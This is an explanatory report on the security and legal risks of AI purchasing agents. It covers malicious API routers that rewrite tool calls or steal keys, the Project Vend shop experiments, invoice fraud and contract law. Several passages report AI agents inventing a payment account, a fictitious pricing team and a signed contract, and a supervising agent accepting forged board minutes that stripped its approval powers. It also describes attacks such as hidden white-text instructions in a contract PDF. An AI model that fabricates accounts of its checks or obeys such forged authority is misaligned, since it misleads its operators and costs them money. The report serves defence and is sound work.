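| Someone used a planted cloud credential after the router saw it | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the test wallet after the router saw its key | 0 | 1 |

The two routers in the second row are among the eight free ones in the first. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only in projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking its user. A buyer who tested either router with 20 requests about toner would have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues could have missed other such routers for the same reason.

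The theft from the wallet came to less than $50. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the use of a planted credential doesn't prove that the tested router's operator stole it. Another router further along the chain could have taken it, or an intruder could have been watching the traffic.

These rates describe paid routers that Liu and colleagues bought on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and free routers they collected from public online communities. Most of the free routers used one of two open-source templates. The researchers didn't test established providers such as OpenRouter and the large cloud companies, or routers that firms run for their own staff.

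Even for the kind of seller in the study, finding one bad router out of 28 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The study is good evidence that malicious routers exist and that paying for a router doesn't guarantee honest service. A clinic that can open an account directly with a major provider has little reason to buy from these sellers.

### Honest routers that reuse other people's access

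An honest router operator may still expose customers by getting cheap access from an unsafe source. Liu and colleagues studied this with two decoys.

First, the researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key of their own in Chinese forums and chat groups where router operators trade access. Other people used it to process 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Provider logs alone couldn't always show whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone in a longer chain had reused the key.

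The second decoy was a set of poorly protected relays, a simple kind of router, on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Outsiders made more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to use the relays, and other services began sending their customers' traffic through them. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that commands could run in all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent ran commands without asking anyone.

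Whoever controls a relay like these can read the traffic and change the replies. Suppose the clinic's router belongs to a well-meaning reseller who has found free capacity online. An attacker who owns that capacity could redirect the $1,800 payment without the clinic or the reseller knowing that the attacker was involved. The clinic should therefore ask where a router's operator gets its access, as well as whether the operator is reputable. The 440 sessions don't show how common this arrangement is, because the researchers could see only the traffic that reached their decoys.

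### Checks on the buyer's side

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router of their own to test three defences that a user can install without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved web domains or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A transparency log keeps a permanent record of requests and replies. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives these results:

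| Defence | Changed command | Swapped software package | Change made only under certain conditions | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

All these figures come from samples the researchers generated. The gate blocked none of the attacks designed to get around it, in which the attacker put a malicious file on an approved domain or planted a script on the machine beforehand. The gate also needs the list of packages, because checking only domains would miss a malicious package with almost the same name as a real one when both come from the same trusted collection.

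Anomaly screening catches far fewer attacks when it has to keep false alarms low. With the false-positive rate held to 1%, it caught 43.5% of changed commands and almost no swapped packages. The log takes up about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. After an attack, it helps the clinic work out which payments and credentials went through a suspect router.

For a buying agent, the gate would check payees and amounts. These checks should be harder to get around than a list of allowed domains, because almost anyone can upload a file to a popular website, but an attacker can't easily withdraw money from an approved shop's account. An attacker could still join an approved marketplace as a seller. The gate should also block any payment instruction it can't interpret.

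The clinic could avoid these routers by connecting directly to the model provider. If it needs several providers, it could run its own router, but that router would hold all the provider keys. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in August 2026.

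### Attacks that leave the task intact

Users may not notice an altered instruction, because the agent can still finish its work. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in July with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each into recorded runs of three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per combination of settings.

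The router could alter the model's reply in four increasingly subtle ways. It could replace the reply with a malicious tool call, add a malicious call to the genuine reply, or add the call and rewrite the explanation to match. In the subtlest method, it used a model to write a new reply that included the malicious call naturally.

The agents' own settings blocked none of the malicious calls. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is only an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on a call that the router inserted afterwards. Some agents can ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same malicious router.

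Fu and colleagues measured the effect on completed work only for the first method, using Claude Code with four models. The share of tasks completed fell by 0.91 percentage points with two of the models and by about 7.3 points with the other two. Runs took 0.3 to 2.1 extra steps on average. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the test used only three tasks and ran each pairing of a task and a malicious call once. Still, a user who looked only at the finished work would have had little reason to suspect anything.

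The router could do the same with a purchase, leaving the $1,800 toner payment unchanged and adding a $150 payment to another account. The toner would arrive as expected, so the clinic would have to match every payment to an order to find the theft.

Fu and colleagues also tested a list of approved domains and packages, which stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. That is lower than the policy gate's 100%, mainly because the attacks were different. Many of Fu and colleagues' malicious calls wrote faulty code or edited files, which such a list doesn't cover.

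Four models acting as independent reviewers stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls. Legitimate actions made up 9% to 53% of everything they blocked. The reviewers avoided the malicious router by connecting directly to their providers. A clinic that can connect its reviewer directly can probably connect its buying agent directly too, so it may not need the router.

### Running a router in sealed hardware

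A router can't alter a message that its operator's computers can't decrypt. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a router that decrypts messages only inside an enclave. An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrator.

The clinic would run a small checking program beside its agent. Before sending a request, the program gets an attestation from the enclave, which is a statement signed by the hardware that includes a fingerprint of the code running inside. If the fingerprint matches the version the clinic approved, the program sends the request. The enclave forwards it unchanged to one of a fixed set of addresses and returns the reply unchanged. The operator's ordinary software still handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account,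 but never receives the decrypted messages.

In tests, AEGIS blocked four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary router: changing commands, swapping packages, making changes only under certain conditions, and copying secrets.

An attestation proves which code is running, but somebody still has to read the code to check that it isn't malicious. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical, and published its fingerprint in a public log so that the operator can't secretly give one customer a different version. They also planted ten flaws in the code to test whether AI agents could find them, and Codex found eight while Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, but a malicious author would presumably hide a flaw more carefully.

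The clinic would also have to trust the hardware, the organisations that issue web certificates, and the model provider. Researchers have broken enclaves before. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, and Xie and colleagues cite work that reconstructed text from such patterns. One of the three services they connected to AEGIS was OpenRouter, which is itself a router and can read whatever reaches it.

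Another possible weakness is that the operator owns the account at the model provider. Liu and colleagues learned about strangers' sessions through a key they owned, so an operator might be able to read customers' requests in the provider's records without breaking into the enclave. That could expose a password or payment key, though it wouldn't let the operator change a payee.

AEGIS adds little delay. A small request takes about 5.7 milliseconds longer, with 2 milliseconds due to the extra protection and the rest to ordinary routing. Starting a session takes another 12 milliseconds. If one toner purchase required forty small requests, AEGIS would add about a quarter of a second in total, while a single call to a model takes about a second. The delay is longer for large messages, at 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request.

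The larger drawbacks are probably missing features and extra upkeep. People use routers partly to convert requests between providers' formats, which the enclave doesn't do. Any change to the trusted code also requires a new review, although the operator can update billing and account management without one.

### What a provider's signature would show

The model provider could also make tampering detectable by signing its replies. Liu and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model's name, the tool, the details of the tool call, the reason the reply ended, and a random number chosen by the client. The agent's software would check the signature before acting.

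If the router changed the account number in the toner payment, the check would fail and the agent would not pay. The random number would stop the router from reusing last month's signed instruction to pay the same shop. The model's name would reveal whether the router had charged for an expensive model but used a cheap one.

The signature would not show whether the model made a good decision. Suppose a shop's listing falsely claims that the $90 cartridge is out of stock, so the model issues an instruction to buy the $98 one. The provider would sign that instruction, and the signature would be valid because nobody changed the instruction afterwards.

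A signature on the reply alone would also not reveal changes to the request. A router could add a sentence telling the model that the clinic prefers a particular shop, and the provider would sign the resulting order. *AEX* (2026), a proposed protocol, ties each signed reply to the request the client sent. This is straightforward if the router forwards requests unchanged, but many routers legitimately add instructions or choose the model.

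Yao and colleagues designed VeriRouter for routers that alter an agent's instructions and whose operators want to keep their methods private. It combines a signed certificate from the provider with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the router prove that it followed approved rules without revealing its private data. The certificate takes about 4 milliseconds. The proofs take an average of 22 seconds for the choice of model and 4 seconds for changes to the request, but in the full system the reply arrived about 4 seconds later than usual. If the router keeps the same model for a whole conversation, the average delay is about a tenth of a second. An independent auditor still has to decide whether the router's rules are acceptable.

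Signatures don't stop a router from copying passwords or payment keys, because it can still read the messages. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes also encrypting the messages between a small program that runs beside the agent and a gateway in front of the model. The gateway can read all of them, so the model provider or someone the buyer trusts equally would have to run it.

No major provider appears to offer a signature buyers can use to check a tool call. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of controls on AI systems, reports that Anthropic signs its models' "thinking" text and that Google also signs some tool calls. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) similarly found that Anthropic's signatures didn't cover tool calls. OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls but doesn't sign them.

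Anthropic and Google check their own signatures when the client sends the signed material back. This doesn't protect the buyer from a router that changes the payee on the way to the agent, because the router can restore the original before returning it to the provider. The check would then pass even though the money had already gone to the attacker.

Some smaller providers sign their replies for customers. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every response from its EigenAI service that covers the model, the prompt and the output. The service joins these parts without separators before signing, which can make it unclear where the prompt ends and the output begins.

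Work on a common standard is at an early stage. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual draft that expires in February 2027, proposes a seal for model replies. Providers also need a reason to adopt such a standard. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that defences have to suit the interests of users, routers and providers. A provider may be willing to sign replies for large companies that use reputable routers, but it has little reason to make resellers of stolen access look more trustworthy.

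## Forged supplier documents and contracts the agent should not make

Someone who can write to a buying agent may only need to claim an authority they don't have, or attach a document that seems to prove they have it, whereas the operator of a model router changes a payment instruction secretly. The best evidence comes from *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. An AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace chat service.

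Most of the people who fooled Claudius were customers and staff testing it or amusing themselves. None of the published accounts describes a criminal attack by a supplier. In the first phase, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real email. The experiment is therefore evidence of what an agent will believe, but it provides almost no evidence of how often suppliers cheat.

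### Claims that nobody checked

The first phase, in spring 2025, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Customers talked Claudius into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also made two mistakes that nobody prompted. Anthropic reports that for a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and that it claimed to have signed a contract with Andon Labs in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. An agent that invents its own payment account could also invent a supplier's, so payment software should take account numbers from a stored record and never from the model's text.

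Anthropic moved to newer models for the second phase and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Claudius became much better at honest business but still accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on a name for its new supervising agent, one employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed this, then confused naming the supervisor with appointing one and announced that Mihir was the chief executive. The experimenters had to reverse the appointment.

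Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines used by more than 500 people in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. People usually tried to trick each machine's agents several times a day. One agent created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

### The forged board papers

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom run its own trial. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Nearly 70 journalists could write to it.

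The Journal's article, republished by To Vima, describes two successful uses of false authority. In the first, the paper's director of data journalism told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit didn't work, but it isn't clear from the accounts which happened.

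After about a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a supervising agent, Seymour Cash. The new version refused price cuts at first. Then a reporter gave Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the paper's staff. She also gave it forged board minutes that named real people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

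Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation may have pushed earlier instructions out of view. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Both would make the result less typical. But the forgery was crude, and a better model might have been more suspicious but still unable to check it, because neither agent had any way to look up who the directors were.

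### What the supervising agent caught and missed

In Anthropic's offices, a supervisor called Seymour Cash had to approve every financial decision. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, neither of which earned the shop any revenue. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour Cash.

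Anthropic's explanation is that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A second approval is worth much less if whatever persuades the first agent also persuades the second. Andon Labs found a different problem with the agents monitoring its vending machines. To save money, the company showed each agent only a short stretch of conversation, so the agent often couldn't tell whether a claim was true.

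An agent may also describe checks that don't exist. When somebody asked who made sure prices were fair, an Andon Labs agent running on gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team. It said the team had a compliance officer and that at least two people reviewed every change, and then it gave four names. A clinic that wants to know whether anyone approved a new supplier should therefore check the approval system's records rather than ask the agent.

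Human reviewers did better, though partly by luck, and stopped one agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have a $1 million budget. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no direct access to payments, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either.

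### The onion contract

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a fixed price. Seymour Cash liked the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference in price. The shop would pay the customer $60 (400 × $0.15) if onions rose to $0.80 a pound, and the customer would pay the shop the same amount if they fell to $0.50.

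Neither agent considered the law until another employee stopped the deal by pointing out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. That is Anthropic's reading of the act, which may be a little too simple. The act bans contracts for the future delivery of onions made on, or under the rules of, a "board of trade", meaning an organised exchange, and this was a private arrangement in an office. However, nobody was going to deliver onions to the shop, so the contract was a bet on their price, and other US rules restrict private bets of that kind.

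A limit on the kinds of contract the agent could make would have caught this, but a spending limit would not, because $260 is a small sum. The clinic could let its agent buy only with the clinic's own purchase order, for stated goods at a stated price and delivery date. A lawyer or the office manager would then see any contract that involves a future price, an automatic renewal or a promise to cover someone else's losses.

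### How much the shops lost

| Shop | Reported loss | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal machine, first version | More than $1,000 | Reached before the supervisor and the forged board papers; the paper later returned the PlayStation |
| An Andon Labs machine's "happy hour" | $49,000, by Andon Labs' reckoning | Almost all of it store credit, not cash |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, 2026 | About $6,000 | Excludes fixed costs |
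| Andon Market, San Francisco, 4 March to 22 June 2026 | Balance down $33,388 | May include rent |

During the happy hour, a customer persuaded the agent to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and then to let him pay the $1,000 from that credit. The sale would have done real damage only if he had spent the credit, and the agent later cancelled the happy-hour orders.

The café and the San Francisco store are later experiments by Andon Labs. AI Engineer (2026), which organises conferences for AI developers, published the company's figures for both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first model to run the café, spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000, and Andon Labs called it "easy to fool". Results improved modestly under GPT-5.5, but Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said conditions had changed too much for a fair comparison.

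Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs started the store by giving a Claude-based agent $100,000, a company credit card and a shop with rent of $7,500 a month. Rent for that period would be about $27,000, which would explain most of the fall if it came out of the same balance. The store was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). None of these accounts attributes a loss to a forged supplier document, and the losses alone aren't evidence of fraud, since many shops run by people lose money too.

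### A forged invoice and a change of bank details

Businesses lost money to forged supplier documents long before they had AI agents. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man named Evaldas Rimasauskas used forged invoices and contracts to get employees at Google and Facebook to pay him more than $100 million. He posed as Quanta Computer, a hardware maker that supplied both companies.

There appears to be no published case of a criminal using a forged invoice or a false notice of changed bank details to make an AI purchasing agent pay. This may be because few agents can yet pay suppliers unaided, or because the affected companies have not disclosed it. Project Vend makes such fraud plausible, since a fake invoice, like the fake board minute used there, depends on the agent taking a document's contents as true.

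Suppose an attacker has a copy of the toner shop's latest order confirmation, perhaps from a compromised email tool like postmark-mcp. The clinic has ordered 20 cartridges at $90, and they arrived on Monday. An invoice fraud could go as follows:

1. On Tuesday the attacker emails the clinic an invoice in the shop's name for $1,800, with the right order number and the attacker's bank account.
2. The agent finds the order, sees that the goods have arrived and confirms that the total is correct.
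3. The agent pays the account on the invoice.
4. On Thursday the genuine invoice arrives, and the agent rejects it as a duplicate.

The fourth step may delay discovery by weeks, until the shop chases its money. The clinic would normally still owe the shop $1,800.

A request to change bank details can do more damage because it diverts every later payment. The attacker writes as the shop's accounts department, says the shop has moved to a new bank, and attaches a letter on headed paper. If the agent can edit supplier records, it replaces the account number. When next month's genuine invoice arrives, the agent pays the attacker. That payment would pass a check against the clinic's list of permitted payees, because the agent has added the attacker's account to it.

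### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

Before paying, accounts departments commonly compare what the business ordered, what arrived and what the supplier billed. Software is well suited to this three-way match because ordinary code can compare the quantities and prices exactly, and persuasive wording in an invoice cannot change the result.

The match catches an invoice for toner that nobody ordered, and one that charges $99 a cartridge instead of $90. It also catches a shop that sends 15 cartridges and bills for 20, an overcharge of $450, but only if someone at the clinic counted them.

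The Tuesday invoice passes because everything the match compares is correct. The code also has to compare the bank account on the invoice with the one the clinic recorded when it took on the shop, and stop the payment if they differ. This check is very easy to add, and without it the match may even help the attacker by making a forged invoice look legitimate.

Matching the invoice to the order and delivery also won't catch an order the agent should not have placed. If someone persuades the agent to order a PlayStation, the order and delivery will be genuine and the invoice will be correct. The clinic therefore needs a limit on what the agent can order without approval. Many purchases, such as a software subscription or a month of cleaning, have no delivery to match, so a member of staff has to confirm that the clinic received the service.

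### Calling a number the clinic already has

When a supplier asks to change its bank details, somebody should call the supplier to confirm the request is real. The phone number must come from the clinic's existing records, because an attacker who forges the letter will put his own number on it.

A call works because an attacker would have to control the shop's phone line as well as its email. It catches even a perfect forgery, because nobody has to judge whether the letter looks right. A call would also have shown that the board papers were false, because any of the named directors could have said that no meeting took place.

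The stored phone number needs as much protection as the bank details. Otherwise an attacker can ask the agent to change the shop's phone number in March and its bank details in April. The person who calls should also ask the shop to read out the new account number, because a busy employee who is asked to confirm a number may say yes without checking it.

An agent with a synthetic voice could make the call, but it would then be deciding whether the answer was good enough. A supplier might change banks once in several years, so a person can easily spare ten minutes to make the call. Payments may be late while the clinic waits for an answer, but an honest supplier should tolerate that. The bank's payee-name check is useful alongside the call but can't replace it.

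### Separating the power to add a supplier from the power to pay

The clinic can prevent the agent from editing supplier records. The office manager adds suppliers and changes their details, and the agent pays only suppliers on the list. Then even an attacker who completely deceives the agent can't make it send money to a new account.

| What happens | Three-way match | Call to a known number | Separate powers |
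|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice for goods nobody ordered | Stops it | Stops it, if anyone calls | Stops it if the payee is new |
| Copy of a real invoice with a new account | Misses it unless it compares accounts | Stops it | Stops it |
| Request to change bank details | Misses it | Stops it | Stops the agent, but the manager may be fooled |
| Approved shop bills for 20 cartridges and sends 15 | Stops it if someone counts | Little help | No help |
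| Agent talked into an unnecessary order from an approved shop | Misses it | No help | No help |

A supervising agent has to be independent of the agent it supervises in practice as well as in title. Claudius and Seymour Cash had separate roles, but the forged minutes reached the supervisor through the agent it was supervising, and both accepted that a document could take away the supervisor's powers. A message should never be able to change who may approve a payment. The clinic should set those permissions in software that neither agent can edit, and a person should have to log in to change them.

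Requiring approval from two people, or from a person and an agent, can fail if an attacker obtains both sets of credentials. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Similarly, if the manager's password is stored on the buying agent's machine, malware there can add a supplier and then pay it.

A small clinic may have only one person who handles money, and giving her sole control of the supplier list makes it easier for her to steal. One of the doctors could check a monthly list of new suppliers and changed accounts, which would usually be short. This arrangement hardly affects purchases from suppliers the clinic already uses, but it prevents the agent from buying from new ones outside working hours. A firm that wants its agent to do that would have to keep a small separate budget for first orders.

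### When the agent's acceptance binds the buyer

A forged invoice creates no contract with the real supplier. But if the agent accepts a genuine seller's terms, the clinic may owe money under a contract that only the agent has read.

In the United States, the starting point is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, completed it in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, sometimes with changes, and it applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which their conduct can show. Section 14 has three rules:

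- Two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms.
- An electronic agent and a person can form a contract, for example when the person does something that he knows will make the program complete the deal.
- Other law, such as the ordinary law of contract, determines what the terms are.

The act defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include a language model that buys toner. Its official commentary treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

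Blaming the AI is therefore a poor defence. But section 14 provides only that a contract may be formed this way, and doesn't settle whether a particular exchange formed one. It also doesn't make a contract valid if it is illegal for other reasons, such as a prohibited onion futures contract.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with mistakes by agents more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law has no legal force until a national legislature enacts it, with or without changes, so a clinic can't rely on it unless the law that governs its contract includes it.

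Article 7 of the Model Law covers attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action something is, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Article 8 covers unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions are both met:

- The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
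- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Under Article 7, an unexpected order is still the clinic's order. Whether the seller can hold the clinic to it depends mainly on what the seller knew.

### A harsh term in plain view

Suppose the toner shop's terms state in ordinary type that the order renews every month, at $21,600 a year, and the agent accepts them.

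The clinic is probably bound under US law. Under Section 14, it cannot avoid the contract by arguing that nobody there read the terms, and courts generally hold a business to terms it had a fair chance to read. Courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair (unconscionable) term, but seldom do so for a business that could have bought elsewhere. State laws on automatic renewal mostly protect consumers.

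The Model Law would probably lead to the same result. The clinic might show that it didn't expect a subscription, but the shop would have no particular reason to know that, since some offices want toner every month. The result could change if the agent had written "one-off purchase" in its request.

The clinic can better protect itself in advance by stating in its purchase order that it accepts only its own terms. Under US sales law, this helps keep out terms that the seller adds later. The protection fails if the agent then clicks "I agree" on the shop's website, so the software also has to block that click.

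### An instruction hidden in the contract file

Suppose a shop sends its contract as a PDF. The visible text is ordinary, but the file also contains an instruction, in white type, for AI systems to accept a $500 handling charge and leave it out of their summary. This is injected text like that in a dishonest product description, but here the shop is trying to create a legal obligation.

If the shop argues that the clinic's agent read the line and agreed to it, that argument should fail. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, under which a party can usually escape a term that the other side obtained by deception. A seller who hides a term from people and shows it to software evidently expects a person to refuse it. This is a prediction, because courts have had little chance to rule on hidden instructions to AI agents.

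Article 8 fits the case well. The clinic couldn't reasonably have expected its agent to obey invisible text, and the shop knew that because it had put the text there.

The outcome is less certain if the shop is innocent, for example because it used a contract template from a supplier that an attacker had compromised. The shop then didn't know about the hidden line and had no obvious reason to suspect it, so the second condition of Article 8 isn't met. The clinic would have to argue that neither side meant to agree to the charge. That argument is good for an invisible fee but weaker if the hidden line only led the agent to accept a visible term.

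In both versions, the clinic should keep the original file as proof, with a fingerprint and the time it arrived. Many agents extract the text of a file and discard the rest, which would lose the evidence that the line was white.

### A seller who knows the agent has made a mistake

Suppose the agent orders 200 cartridges instead of 20, for $18,000. The shop has sold the clinic 20 cartridges every few months for three years. An employee notices the unusual quantity but ships all 200 without saying anything.

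The act's special rule on errors doesn't help the clinic. Section 10 lets an individual undo certain mistakes he makes when dealing with another party's electronic agent, but here the program made the mistake. The ordinary law of mistake still applies. Many US courts let a party cancel a contract because of its own serious mistake if the other party had reason to know of it, unless the first party had taken on that risk. The clinic has a strong case, although the shop could argue that anyone who lets an unsupervised agent order goods has accepted such risks. The Model Law would also favour the clinic, because the shop knew that the order was unexpected.

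A new supplier, by contrast, would have no earlier orders to compare, and 200 cartridges is a normal quantity for a hospital, so the clinic would probably be bound. But if the supplier had received a signed mandate with a $2,000 limit, it could hardly claim to have thought the clinic intended an $18,000 order. Limits that sellers can see therefore have some legal value even when the payment software fails to enforce them.

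Deciding what the seller knew is harder when the seller is also software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer of the software that profited had known and intended, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and let the trades stand. Those programs followed fixed rules, but a selling agent built on a language model might write in its reasoning that an order looks like an error and accept it anyway. It is unclear whether a court would treat that reasoning as the seller's own knowledge.

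## Who bears the loss: supplier contracts and payment rules

When an agent's purchase goes wrong, the buyer, the seller, the agent's provider and the bank may each have a plausible argument that someone else should pay. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many of these disputes will depend on who can prove their account of events. A business buyer can improve its position in advance through its contracts. Payment law covers some of what the contracts leave out, but it protects businesses less than consumers.

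### Terms a buyer can ask for

The clinic has separate contracts with the toner shop, the company that supplies its agent, the model provider and the bank, and it can agree to different terms in each.

| Term | Main effect | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limits on the agent's authority | Prevents large unauthorised orders | The shop agrees not to accept orders above $2,000 | Allows overcharging below the limit |
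| Ban on text designed to manipulate agents | Deters, and supports a claim for compensation | A hidden instruction in a listing breaches the contract | The clinic needs a copy of the text |
| Fixed procedure for changing bank details | Prevents redirected payments | A new account takes effect only after a call to a stored number | Fails if the clinic skips the call |
| Software provenance | Prevents or detects substituted software | The agent's provider installs only packages built from named repositories | Doesn't catch a dishonest publisher |
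| Breach notice | Detects | A supplier reports a stolen key within hours | The supplier has to notice first |
| Audit | Detects | An independent auditor examines a router's logs | Expensive for a small buyer |
| Matching duties on subcontractors | Extends the other protections | A router can't pass traffic to an unapproved reseller | The clinic may have no direct claim against the subcontractor |
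| Indemnity | Compensates | The agent's provider repays a payment its software altered | Depends on the provider's money and any cap |
| Right to cut off access | Prevents further loss | The clinic cancels a tool's keys at once, without a notice period | Doesn't recover earlier payments |

The clinic could ban hidden text, instructions addressed to AI systems, and false statements about price, stock or compatibility. The ban on false statements matters most, because a false stock claim needn't involve hidden text or instructions. A general ban on "manipulation" would be too vague, because ordinary advertising is also meant to influence buyers.

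A procedure for changing bank details also helps determine who pays if a fraud succeeds. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2014), a buyer sent about $570,000 to a fraudster who had emailed it new payment instructions. A federal court in Florida made the buyer bear the loss because the buyer could have called the seller to check. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a fraudster took over a seller's email account and diverted the payment for 20 vehicles. The appeals court sent the case back for a decision on how much each side's carelessness had contributed to the loss. The parties can avoid this dispute by agreeing in the contract that the clinic owes nothing more once it has paid the account confirmed under the procedure.

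The deadline for a breach notice has to reflect how quickly a thief can use stolen credentials. After the October attack on LiteLLM, the thief was testing them within hours. A supplier that took the 72 hours often allowed in security contracts would have told its customers far too late. The clinic should ask the supplier to agree to warn it immediately if a payment key may have leaked, even if the supplier doesn't yet know the cause.

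The clinic also needs access to the agent's records. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises companies to check whether their contracts give them the logs and records of intent they would need in a dispute. A general right to audit may not be enough if the provider deletes those records after 30 days and a card dispute begins after 60.

### Published clauses and actual terms

The European Commission has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, last updated in March 2025. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, record-keeping and audit, but leave liability, payment and the governing law to the rest of the contract. An expert group set up by the Commission also published voluntary clauses for cloud services in 2025, with separate modules on security, termination and liability. The clinic could borrow from both sets, but would have to write its own ban on text aimed at AI agents that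 make purchases.

Suppliers' standard terms usually offer much less. Most of LiteLLM's free library is under the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability. The 2025 commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited each company's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both companies also promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but that wouldn't help a customer whose agent had paid the wrong shop.

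Card network rules place some duties on the company that supplies the agent. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Visa requires providers of agentic payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. A provider that follows these rules can probably avoid network penalties, but its customer can still sue it for exceeding the authority the customer gave it. Mondaq sees most of the legal uncertainty in such claims.

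Executives at an Indian banking conference suggested a sensible way to divide these losses. Nirav Kamdar of Amazon Pay, quoted by Lukka (2026) in *BFSI Summit*, said the customer could be responsible if the mandate lacked suitable safeguards. If the mandate was clear and the agent went outside it, the regulated company responsible for the agent could bear the consequences. This proposal doesn't settle who bears the loss when a false listing leads the agent to make a bad purchase within its mandate.

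### Caps, insolvency and standard terms

Suppose the clinic pays $30 a month for its agent and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the agent sends $1,800 to a thief, the clinic can recover at most $360 from the provider. An indemnity doesn't help with the other $1,440 unless the contract exempts the indemnity from the cap.

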